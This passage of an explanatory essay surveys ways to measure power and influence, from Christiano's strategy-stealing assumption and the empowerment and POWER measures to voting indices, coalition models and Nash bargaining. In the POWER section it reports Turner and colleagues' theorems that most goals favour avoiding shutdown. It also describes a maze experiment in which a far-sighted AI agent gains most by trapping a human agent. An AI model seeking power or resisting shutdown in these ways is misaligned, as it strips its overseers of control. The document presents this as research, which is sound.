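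In Christiano's version, as he explained in the comments, an aligned AI would find its strategy by using whatever procedure its rival had used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it. Dai objected that the rival has a definite final goal to plan for, but an AI serving undecided humans does not. Christiano replied that even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should do no worse than if it looked for a strategy "instrumentally useful for a variety of long-term goals".

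This makes spying unnecessary, but it requires AI systems that can plan for humans as well as an unaligned AI plans for itself. Building such systems is the alignment problem, which Christiano listed first among the eleven ways he thought his assumption could fail.

### No unit of measurement

Taylor's game has two obvious quantities, the number of players in a coalition and its share of the prize. Christiano's assumption needs counterparts for both, since it compares "similarly sized" groups that get a "similar amount" of flexible influence. He measures size by resources, at least in his starting case, but gives neither a unit for flexible influence nor a procedure for measuring it.

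Nobody can measure flexible influence directly with the current definition. This matters less while the assumption holds that every group can match what any other group of its size can do. Shares of resources are then a reasonable guide to shares of influence, so a forecaster can count resources instead, although Baldwin's problem of exchange rates between different kinds of resources remains. When the assumption fails, resources are no longer a reliable guide, and the forecaster needs to measure flexible influence directly.

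Suppose an AI system controls 1 percent of the world's computing capacity, a tenth of 1 percent of its money and no land. It could count as one player in 100 or one in 1,000, depending on whether we measure computing capacity or money. The choice matters little here, because humans are guaranteed either 99 or 99.9 percent of the prize, but it matters a lot when the sides are closer. A coalition that believes it has 55 percent of the total resources can expect at least half of the prize under Taylor's conditions. If a different exchange rate between resources would put it at 45 percent, it may have no guarantee.

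The lack of a unit also makes failed predictions hard to diagnose. If a group with 10 percent of the world's resources ends up deciding half of what happens, it may have had more flexible influence than its resources suggested, or it may have had only 10 percent of the flexible influence while others failed to use strategies open to them. An analyst would need an independent measure of flexible influence, taken beforehand, to tell which explanation is right.

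*Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy Stealing* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, comes closest to a formula for flexible influence. Hubinger starts with a measure of how well an AI system pursues a particular goal. He ranks the possible actions by how well they serve the goal, then finds the fraction q for which a random pick from the top q would do as well as the system does. The system's score is −log₂ q bits. A system that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of actions scores 10 bits, and one that matches a random pick from the top 1/16 scores 4.

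Hubinger then applies this to a method of building AI systems by asking how much the score varies when people use the method for different goals. If the method scores 10 bits for making a company money and 4 bits for making the world a better place, the standard deviation is 3 bits. He considers a method compatible with strategy stealing if this figure is small across the goals that people might want AI systems to pursue. He worried that a company's chief executive might give a system with uneven scores more and more influence because it made money so well, and that the executive's other aims would lose out.

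The formula captures one requirement of flexible influence, that an actor's abilities should not favour one use over another. It doesn't measure how much influence the actor has. A method that scores 2 bits for every goal and one that scores 20 bits for every goal both have a standard deviation of zero, and the formula leaves out what either system owns and whom it faces. The scores also depend on the starting set of actions and the probability of drawing each one at random, so two analysts can get different figures for the same system.

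### A default, not a measurement

Christiano accepted that there was no clean argument for his assumption, but called it "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". His case rests mainly on control of resources, the kind of influence that matters most today. Most ways of gathering resources seem open to actors with any aims, so he thought the assumption was a reasonable default. He added that someone who found enough ways for it to fail might eventually stop treating it as a default.

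He also wanted to be able to argue that a particular AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held, and then to examine the assumption separately. This only requires checking whether humans have an equivalent to each strategy open to an unaligned AI, not measuring anyone's flexible influence. A forecaster can make the same check for any two rivals. If one clearly lacks an equivalent to the other's strategy, the resource count may be misleading, but the check doesn't show how far to adjust the forecast.

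Dai pointed out that the discussion, including some of his own and Christiano's comments, kept switching between the claim that humans could capture a similar amount of flexible influence and the claim that this would lead to a good outcome. The influence alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because people can waste it or make an irreversible decision before they have worked out what they want.

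The 23 readers who answered a poll attached to the post were mostly sceptical of the assumption. Their median probability that it is a good enough approximation to act on was 28 percent, and only four went above 50 percent. The respondents were self-selected forum members, so the poll is weak evidence of wider expert opinion. It is also hard to say what observation would prove either side right, because flexible influence has no unit.

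## The range of goals an actor can reach

One way to measure an actor's flexible influence is to count the goals it could still reach. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several ways to count them, but disagree about whether to include everything an actor can bring about or only the things someone might want.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005, which ignores goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes it as the capacity of the channel from an actor's actions to future states of the world.

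The idea comes from the theory of communication. Suppose an actor could send messages only by acting, and a friend could read them only by looking at the state of the world afterwards. Empowerment is the largest number of bits the actor could get across on average:

E = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the actor's sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows the last of them. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits someone learns about A by seeing S′. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing A at random. The actor need not behave randomly, because the maximum measures how much its actions could affect S′.

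If every sequence of actions has one certain result, E is log₂ of the number of different results. For example, a graduate can join her family's firm for life, or take a course and then become a doctor, a teacher or an engineer, also for life. Before she chooses, four careers are open to her, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once she is on the course, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if she joins the firm instead, it is zero.

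### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a value. V\*(s, γ) is the most value an actor with that goal can expect to collect from state s onwards, if each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Their measure, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, averages this over many possible goals:

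POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the value of the actor's current state, which the actor can no longer affect. The factor in front converts a total over time into a value per step.

To calculate the graduate's POWER, suppose the value of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. In the firm she has no further choice, so she can expect a value of 1/2. On the course she can pick the best of three careers. The largest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so her POWER there is 3/4. Her POWER before choosing between the firm and the course is 4/5 if she is patient (γ close to 1).

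Three times out of four, the best of the four careers is one she can reach only by taking the course, so most goals give her a reason to take it. Turner and colleagues prove theorems of this kind for a wide class of environments, including many in which somebody can shut the actor down. In those environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown, which would leave the actor with no options.

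They also show that two states have nearly the same POWER for a patient actor if it can move between them in a single step in either direction. With values between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their POWER differs by at most 0.01. A patient actor therefore loses POWER mainly through steps it cannot quickly undo, such as cutting down an ancient forest.

### Where the two disagree

Both measures rank the graduate's positions in the same order, but their rankings can differ when chance affects the results. Suppose one control panel has three buttons, each with a different and certain result. Another has four buttons, each with two equally likely results that no other button can produce. Someone who sees the result can always tell which of the four buttons the actor pressed, so the second panel gives more empowerment. But the actor can't choose which of a button's two results occurs, so the second panel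 gives less POWER.

| Panel | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 buttons, certain results | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 4 buttons, certain results | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 4 buttons, each a coin toss between two results | 2 bits | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of results an actor can reach with certainty always adds one bit of empowerment, but it adds less to POWER each time. Going from 4 results to 8 raises POWER from 0.80 to 0.89, and going from 8 to 16 raises it only to 0.94, because the best of many options is hard to improve on.

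How long an actor can stay in a place matters too. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an actor can stay where it is or visit a second place, but it has to come straight back. In another, it can stay in either place. Both actors could be in either place after any number of steps, so each has 1 bit of empowerment by Klyubin's definition. For a patient actor, POWER is 0.58 in the first example and 0.67 in the second, because the first actor can be in the second place at most half of the time.

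The most serious disagreement concerns options that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has four possible goals and three moves. Under one arrangement, each move can flip one of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or do nothing. Eight possibilities per move make 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment in a version that counts the whole sequence of states. Under the other arrangement, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is more than 5 bits higher with the switches, although they leave the person unable to reach any goal.

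In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that his own measure seemed better than empowerment for quantifying an agent's power. The example of the switches supports this view, but only if we can say which goals count.

### Whose goals count?

Suppose the family firm lets the graduate choose among five desks. If each desk counts as a separate state with its own random value, the firm's POWER rises to 5/6, while the course's stays at 3/4. If the desks have the same value as each other under every goal, the firm's POWER stays at 1/2. The two results for the firm come from applying the same formula to different distributions of goals.

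An extreme distribution of goals can produce almost any ranking. If the only goal we consider is working in the family firm, the firm has a POWER of 1 and the course has 0. Turner and colleagues note that in their own example, even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if every goal in the distribution is to be there.

They ask what holds for most distributions over goals. Of the four goals that each value a single career and nothing else, one favours the firm and three favour the course. More generally, if one position offers a copy of everything another offers and more, relabelling the states turns most distributions that favour the position with fewer options into ones that favour the position with more. This supports a claim about typical goals, but not about any particular actor. It also depends on what we treat as a separate state. If we treated each desk as a separate state, five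 desks would count as five careers.

For a forecaster, the distribution over goals is a prediction about what an actor may come to want. Selling an ancient forest for timber raises its owner's POWER if nearly all the goals we consider require cash, and lowers it if enough of them require old trees.

### Ranking positions without a distribution

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a framework that does not require choosing a distribution. It represents an actor's situation as a finite decision tree and describes each position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from there. Each lottery is the probability distribution over final outcomes that results from a strategy the actor could follow.

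We can rank two positions by comparing these sets. If one set contains every lottery in the other, and more, an actor that maximizes expected utility can do at least as well from the larger set, whatever it wants. The graduate's position before her choice ranks above both the course and the firm, because it includes everything either offers.

The course and the firm, however, can't be ranked against each other, because she can't become a doctor from the firm or join the firm from the course. Adding ten more careers to the course would not change this, because the firm would still offer something the course does not. Tarsney proves that no notion of power useful for most final goals can rank all the options an actor might face, unless we know something about what the actor wants.

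He thinks the idea tells us more about actors with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An actor that could bring about any outcome would have a set that included everyone else's. Among ordinary rivals, one actor's set seldom includes another's. A general may be able to close the roads and a newspaper owner to publish a scandal, but if neither can do what the other can, we can't rank them by inclusion. Avoiding the distribution therefore makes it harder to compare different kinds of actors.

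### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, ask how many goals a person can effectively attain. They designed their measure for AI systems whose purpose would be to increase human power, and derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. If C is the person's chance of attaining a goal when pursuing it, with a discount for delay, then individual power is

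I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ).

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. The four buttons with guaranteed results give the person four goals with C = 1, so I = log₂ 4 = 2 bits for any ζ. On the panel with coin tosses, the person can aim for any of eight results and has a 1/2 chance of getting it. At ζ = 1 the sum is 8 × 1/2 = 4, which also gives 2 bits. At ζ = 2 the sum is 8 × 1/4 = 2, which gives 1 bit.

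Heitzig and Potham rule out ζ = 1 with an axiom they call reliability preference. It requires power to increase when some probability of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, a person should gain power if their chances of attaining two goals change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7. With ζ = 1, the sum of the chances, each raised to the exponent ζ, stays at 1. With ζ = 2 it rises from 0.52 to 0.58, and below ζ = 1 it falls.

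The other axioms settle the rest of the formula. Four of them lead to a sum over goals:

- The names of the goals make no difference.
- A better chance at any goal means more power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two positions does not affect which position ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

A further axiom, that delaying all goals equally should not change the ranking, makes each term in the sum a power of C. Together with reliability preference, it implies that ζ is greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power in unrelated areas of life add up. Someone who can choose freely among four outcomes at work and eight at home has 32 combinations, which gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits at work and 3 at home.

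Reliability preference is the debatable axiom, at least for forecasting. At ζ = 1, the sum divided by the number of goals is the average chance of attaining a goal picked at random (leaving delay aside). Someone who is certain to attain any of four goals out of eight, but none of the others, succeeds half of the time on average, and so does someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of the eight. A forecaster who doesn't know which goal will come up has no reason to rate the first person higher. Heitzig and Potham wanted a ζ above 1 for a different purpose, to give AI systems an incentive to reduce uncertainty. They suggested ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetric. With eight mutually exclusive outcomes, complete control scores 3 bits, and a person who has a one-in-eight chance of each outcome whatever they do scores −3 bits.

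Their formula also differs from POWER and empowerment in modeling how the person actually behaves, including their mistakes. Suppose someone facing a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With 4 options, they succeed 87 percent of the time and, at ζ = 2, have 1.6 bits of power. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, their chance of picking the one they want falls to 17 percent and their power to 1.5 bits, less than with 4. Empowerment would keep rising, to 6.6 bits with 100 options, because it assumes the person can pick any option without error.

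### What attainment implies about empowerment

A person who can reliably attain different goals must have some influence over the world, or their choice of goal would make no difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define goal revelation as the number of bits an observer would learn, from watching events unfold, about which goal the person was pursuing. They then prove that

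B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment,

where B is a minimum that increases with individual power. This form of the result assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand and that no course of events satisfies two of them.

The proof imagines an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. With N goals, this guess is right with a probability of at least 2^I/N, and nobody could guess so well without information about the goal. If e = 1 − 2^I/N is the largest possible error rate, and the guess is better than chance, a standard inequality gives

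B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. The panel with coin tosses has N = 8 and, at ζ = 1, I = 2, so e is 1/2 and B is about 0.6 bits. Its actual empowerment is 2 bits, so the guarantee can be loose.

The converse is false, as the seven useless switches show. Goal revelation does not guarantee success either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person with two goals and a device that works 90 percent of the time. If somebody swaps the controls, pursuing either goal produces the other result. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never reaches it.

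The three quantities also diverge in less contrived cases. The same researchers simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five goals. The proven order held in all 50,000 states. But the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 58 percent of the environments, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest B in 42 percent. The simulation had no useless switches or swapped controls, so it probably overstates how well the measures agree in general.

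### When others are acting too

All of these calculations include other people's behaviour, usually as part of the environment. If a guard always locks the door at six, leaving at seven isn't one of the prisoner's options. If the guard sometimes forgets to lock it, the prisoner's score depends on how often that happens.

Others can also raise an actor's score by becoming predictable. Heitzig and Potham show that, in a simple setting, an AI system trying to increase a person's power does at least as well by committing to a rule for how it will behave. The person can then plan around the rule.

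Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended POWER to games in which everyone has goals and chooses a strategy. He fixed all the players' strategies and asked how well each player could do by changing only its own:

POWER of player i = average over i's possible goals of the best expected reward i can get, given the others' strategies.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben play rock-paper-scissors for a prize of 1, which they split if they tie. Ana always plays rock and Ben always plays paper. Ana could win the whole prize by switching to scissors, so her POWER is 1. Ben's is also 1, because paper already wins him the whole prize. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only one prize. If both choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, neither can do better than an expected 1/2, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

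Stavrianos proved that in any game whose rewards have a constant sum, total POWER is never less than that sum, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. Away from equilibrium, the total includes both what a player who makes a mistake could have won and what the opponent can win because of it. He inferred that power becomes scarcer as players improve, so that when one player gains it, another tends to lose it.

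In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) looked for a similar effect between players whose goals were independent instead of opposed. They placed two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, in a maze with 31 open cells. They generated each agent's goals by assigning random values to combinations of the two agents' positions, and calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 combinations.

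Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation was −0.54 when the agents planned a short way ahead and −0.32 when they planned far ahead. In a second version, the agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other's path. This changed the correlation to −0.45 for both short and long planning. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart. The far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

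The experiment gave the AI agent a large advantage because the human agent learned to pursue its goals alone in the maze and never adjusted to the AI agent, which then learned the best response to the human agent's behavior. The negative correlations show that unrelated goals can still produce conflict over positions. However, a human who could adapt might lose less.

### Having options and getting results

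Ana and Ben have equal POWER, but Ben wins every time. POWER assumes that each player will make its best move, and Ana does not. With an accurate model of both players, Heitzig and Potham's formula can distinguish them, because Ana's chance of winning is 0 and Ben's is 1. But a forecaster with such a model would already know who was going to win. Similarly, each player's POWER at a Nash equilibrium equals its expected reward, which a forecaster can find only by solving the game.

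The three shareholders with 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes show what else can affect the scores. Suppose again that the two large holders agree nine times in ten, and that the small holder's wishes are independent of theirs. Each holder's goal is for a proposal to pass or fail, and achieving that goal earns a reward of 1.

| | Votes decided | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each large holder | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.95 |
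| Small holder | 10% | 0.007 bits | 0.55 |

POWER here is the chance of ending up on the winning side. It includes what Barry called luck, so even a holder with no vote would score 0.5. Empowerment leaves luck out because it depends only on how much a holder's vote changes the result. POWER is therefore the better guide to who will be satisfied with the outcome, while empowerment is the better guide to whose vote will have made a difference.

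Any score for an individual also leaves out what groups can do. If all three holders vote independently, each has a 3/4 chance of getting its way, which at ζ = 2 gives 0.17 bits of Heitzig and Potham's individual power. Any two acting together can pass or block anything, which gives them 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could calculate power for groups this way, but they do not develop the idea. They also leave open how to treat one person's ability to affect another's power.

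A wide range of options may also be irrelevant to the dispute at hand. Suppose a mining company can attain any of eight goals elsewhere for certain, which gives it 3 bits, while a village can only allow or block a mine on its land, which gives it 1 bit. In a dispute over that mine, the village decides. The company's higher score is useful to a forecaster who doesn't yet know what the company will want, which is the situation Christiano had in mind when he defined flexible influence. Once the issue is known, the forecaster needs each side's chance of getting its way on that issue, and the total over all other goals is little help in estimating that chance.

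## Leverage: votes, coalitions and threats

In the dispute over the mine, the village has leverage because the company needs its consent. How much others need an actor depends partly on who else is involved, so its leverage can change while its resources stay the same. An actor's leverage can even rise while its share of the resources falls. When the European Economic Community admitted three new countries in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes in the Community's Council of Ministers fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but its voting power rose because it had none under the old rules.

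### Pivotal votes

From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

A voter is pivotal if changing its vote changes the result. The method of counting cases for the three shareholders also works for larger bodies. With n voters,

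power of voter i = (divisions of the others in which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The five members other than Belgium could vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Belgium was pivotal when they cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. This happened when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries voted in favour, with or without Luxembourg, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 cases. France was pivotal when the other five members cast between 8 and 11 votes in favour, which makes 10 cases.

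Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of this kind in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's count of pivotal positions by the total for all voters, so the results add up to 100 percent. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts 42 pivotal positions in the 1958 Council, of which France has 10, or 24 percent.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their index, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total to 12 or more, and a member's index is the share of all orders in which it is pivotal. Since Luxembourg is never pivotal, we can leave it out and look at the 120 orders of the other five. Belgium is pivotal only when it comes fourth, after the Netherlands and two of the three large countries. There are three ways to choose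 the two large countries and six ways to order the first three members, so Belgium is pivotal in 18 orders out of 120, or 15 percent.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Pivotal in | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 of 32 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 of 32 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 of 32 | 0% | 0% |

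*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes a way to price a vote. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if the Council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and knows nothing about what the ministers want. Control of Belgium's vote would be worth up to £187,500 to the investor, because Belgium is pivotal in 6 of the 32 cases. France's vote would be worth up to £312,500 and Luxembourg's nothing.

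We can't add these values to find a coalition's power. If France, Germany and Belgium voted as one, their joint vote would be pivotal in 75 percent of cases, although their separate figures add up to 81 percent.

### Influence or a share of the prize

The two indices nearly agree about the 1958 Council, but they can differ widely. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members and no veto from the five permanent ones. Ignoring abstentions, a permanent member is pivotal in 5.2 percent of divisions and any other member in 0.5 percent, so a permanent member is about 10 times as powerful by the Banzhaf index. By the Shapley–Shubik index, it is about 105 times as powerful. The Shapley–Shubik index gives every coalition size the same total weight, so it gives substantial weight to nearly unanimous coalitions, where only the permanent members are pivotal.

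Felsenthal and Machover argue that the indices measure different things. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over whether a bill passes. Shapley and Shubik estimated each voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, such as ministerial posts. The random order is only a way to calculate this share, not a description of how coalitions form. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can define such a share consistently, because there is no generally accepted theory of bargaining among more than two parties. They also cite Dennis Leech's study of companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index came closer than the Shapley-Shubik index to experts' judgements of the large shareholders' power.

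In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to block action from the power to get something done. A permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked every resolution that passes. But if all votes are equally likely to go either way, it could have rescued only 2.7 percent of the resolutions that fail by changing its vote. Forecasters therefore need different numbers to judge whether China can stop a resolution and whether it can get one adopted.

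### Rules without preferences

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected in 1999 to using these indices for the European Union because the indices ignore what governments want. Governments' preferences can change how often a country is pivotal. If France and Germany had always agreed in the 1958 Council and the others had voted independently, Belgium would have been pivotal in 12.5 percent of cases instead of 18.75, and Italy in 37.5 percent instead of 31.25, with no change in either country's number of votes or in the voting rule.

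In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) replied that the indices leave out preferences on purpose. They measure the power that a rule gives its members, treating the rule as an "empty shell". People who write a constitution need to know how much power that is, because governments and alliances change while the rule stays in place. Britain and Spain, for example, might be opponents on fishing and allies on the next issue.

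Garrett and Tsebelis also objected that the Council is only one part of a longer procedure. The European Commission drafts proposals, Parliament and the Council amend them, and ministers often agree before they vote. Felsenthal and Machover answered that analysts can combine the rules of several bodies into one model, and that ministers negotiate knowing what would happen if they voted.

This is a good defence of the indices as tools for designing constitutions, but accepting it means accepting much of what Garrett and Tsebelis said about forecasting. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, also acknowledges that the indices may be of little help in predicting a particular vote. They are more useful for votes far in the future, when nobody yet knows the issues or who will be in government. For a vote next week, a forecaster should start from the rule and add any information about the members' preferences.

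### Coalitions that hold together

Voting indices count coalitions regardless of whether they would last. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, study a society in which members of a winning coalition can turn on each other. Each person has a fixed amount of power, which we can think of as a number of guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else for good. Part of that group can then do the same to the rest of it. When the eliminations stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

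A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to take over and stable itself. This definition sounds circular, but we can apply it by starting with the smallest groups:

1. One person alone is stable.
2. Two people with unequal power are not stable, because the stronger one can eliminate the other and keep everything.
3. Three people with unequal power are stable if the strongest has less power than the other two combined. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, knowing that the stronger one would turn on them next.

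Suppose four people have 3, 4, 5 and 10 guns. The strongest person has 10 of the 22 guns, which is too few to win alone. No one can safely join this person, who has more guns than any two of the others combined and could eliminate any partners afterwards. The other three have 12 guns between them, and their coalition is stable because none of them has as many guns as the other two combined. They therefore eliminate the strongest person, who gets nothing despite having 45 percent of the guns, and divide the prize in the ratio 3:4:5.

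Voting indices give a very different result. If the four people were voters with these weights and needed a majority, the strongest would be pivotal in six of the eight possible combinations of the other voters, and each of the others in two. The strongest would therefore have half of the total power by both indices. The indices count coalitions of 10 with 3, 4 or 5, which can win a vote but would not last after winning in this model.

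Being strong is not always a disadvantage. If four people have 2, 4, 7 and 10 guns, the one with 2 loses out. The three strongest form a stable group because 10 is less than 4 + 7. In every other group of three, one member has more guns than the other two combined and could dominate them.

In the first example, the strongest person would do better with fewer guns. If they destroyed 5.5 of their 10 guns, leaving 4.5, and the others kept theirs, the two weakest people would rather join them than the person with 5, because each would keep more of the prize. The person who disarmed would then get 4.5/11.5, or 39 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that people may want to disarm for this reason, to commit themselves to not overpowering their partners.

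Changing the rule can also change who wins. If eliminating people required more than 70 percent of a group's guns instead of half, the ruling coalition would consist of the people with 3, 4 and 10 guns. The person with 10 would get 59 percent of the prize instead of nothing, and the person with 5 would get nothing.

The model's result depends largely on the assumption that nobody can make a binding promise. If courts could enforce a deal, the strongest person could offer the one with 5 guns half of the prize, more than the 42 percent they get in the coalition of three, and the pair's 15 guns would be enough to win. Acemoglu and colleagues think the assumption suits politics, because nobody can write an enforceable contract about future political decisions. It is less suited to companies and states with working courts. The assumption that coalition members share in proportion to their power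 has some support, since several studies have found that parties' shares of cabinet posts closely follow their shares of seats. But those parties don't permanently eliminate their partners, so the studies don't test the model's main mechanism.

### What happens if talks fail

In many negotiations, everyone has to agree. Suppose a singer and a theatre can earn 100 from a concert if they agree on how to split it. The disagreement point is what each gets if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they would choose the split that maximizes

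(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their shares and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. He showed that no other rule satisfies four conditions. The parties waste nothing, and parties in identical positions get the same. The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference, and neither does removing options that the parties would not have chosen.

If both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is largest at 50 each. If the singer would get 40 without a deal and the theatre still nothing, the concert adds only 60. They divide this equally, so the singer gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the theatre gets 30. The theatre may own a hundred times as much as the singer, but if each side values every additional unit equally, that wealth matters only if it changes what one of them would get without a deal.

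This result depends on how the singer gets the 40. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) distinguishes a disagreement payoff from an outside option. Suppose the 40 is an outside option, such as another booking that the singer can take only by leaving the talks for good. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in 1989 that a threat to take it is not credible, because the singer would give up 50 to get 40. On this view, the split stays at 50/50. If the booking were worth 60, the threat would be credible and the theatre would have to offer 60. The 70/30 split makes more sense if the 40 is a disagreement payoff and the talks might collapse whatever the two sides do. The 40 then affects how much each side stands to lose from a collapse.

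Vohra and Ray extend this reasoning to groups that can leave together. They show that, under conditions similar to Nash's, an individual's disagreement payoff always affects the division, but a group's threat affects it only if the group would otherwise get less than it could by leaving.

For example, suppose a singer, a pianist and a violinist can earn 90 together, and each gets nothing without a deal. They split the money equally, 30 each. If the singer and the pianist could earn 50 as a duo, the split would stay the same, because they already get 60 between them. If they could earn 72, they would need at least that much to stay, so the split would become 36, 36 and 18. If the duo had no offer but the singer had a disagreement payoff of 15, the split would change to 40, 25 and 25, even though 15 is less than the singer's original 30.

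A forecaster who counts every possible alliance as leverage will therefore overestimate an actor's power. Vohra and Ray also find that when coalitions affect one another, as rival cartels do, the threat of breakaways can make every efficient arrangement unworkable. This is another reason to doubt Christiano's expectation that competing groups will eventually reach an efficient outcome.

### The cost of using power

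Dahl's measure M covers only actor A's effect on what actor B does. Harsanyi argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games* (1962) that an adequate measure must also include the cost to A of acquiring or using power over B, and the cost to B of refusing. He called the second cost the strength of A's power.

Suppose carrying out the threat to fail Jones would cost Dahl's professor $500 worth of time in appeals, and promising Jones $500 to read the book would work just as well. M is 0.98 either way. But the professor pays the reward if Jones reads the book, which is 99 percent likely, so the promise costs $495 on average. The professor carries out the threat only if Jones doesn't read it, so the threat costs $5 on average.

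The cost of refusal indicates how much more the professor could demand. If reading the book would cost Jones $100 worth of time and failing the course would cost him $2,000, the professor could probably make him read several more books. We can't see this from M, because it is already close to its maximum. If failing would cost Jones only $110, M might be almost as high for one book but would fall sharply for two.

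These costs are also easier to estimate beforehand than M, which requires knowing how likely B is to give in. Before either side makes a demand, an observer can estimate what a strike would cost the employer and what it would cost the union.

When both sides can put pressure on each other, Harsanyi used a different measure based on bargaining theory. How much a side loses by refusing then depends on what both sides would do if they failed to agree. A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962), extended his approach to larger groups.

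### The power to destroy

Suppose the singer has no other booking but could publish a story that would cost the theatre 40. Nash later extended his theory to cover threats like this, assuming that each side commits itself beforehand to what it will do if the talks fail. The threat changes the disagreement point. If publishing would cost the theatre h and the singer c, the Nash solution gives the singer

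50 + (h − c)/2.

| If talks fail | Singer gets | Theatre gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gains or loses | 50 | 50 |
| Singer gains 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Theatre loses 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Theatre loses 40, singer loses 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Both lose 40 | 50 | 50 |

In this model, the singer gains as much from being able to destroy 40 of the theatre's money at no personal cost as from having 40 to fall back on. A threat that would hurt both sides equally gains the singer nothing, however much damage it would do.

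The theatre has to believe the threat. If publishing would cost the singer 10, publishing after the talks have failed would only leave her worse off, so the theatre may ignore the threat. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's argument about outside options applies here too. An actor who would lose by carrying out a threat needs a way to commit to it, or a reason to carry it out anyway, such as a reputation that will matter in later negotiations. The theatre also has to believe that the singer will keep quiet if it pays, because otherwise it gains nothing by paying.

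Whether the power to destroy counts as influence depends on the measure. An inventory of the singer's resources would include money she could live on without a deal, but probably not the story. Empowerment counts the choice between publishing and keeping quiet as up to one bit, even if she has no interest in doing either. POWER rises if some of the goals we consider favour publication. If all she wants is money, the story raises her POWER only if we take into account that the theatre would pay for her silence. Flexible influence has no unit, so it is harder to assess, but money she gets from the theatre is flexible in Christiano's sense, unlike the damage itself.

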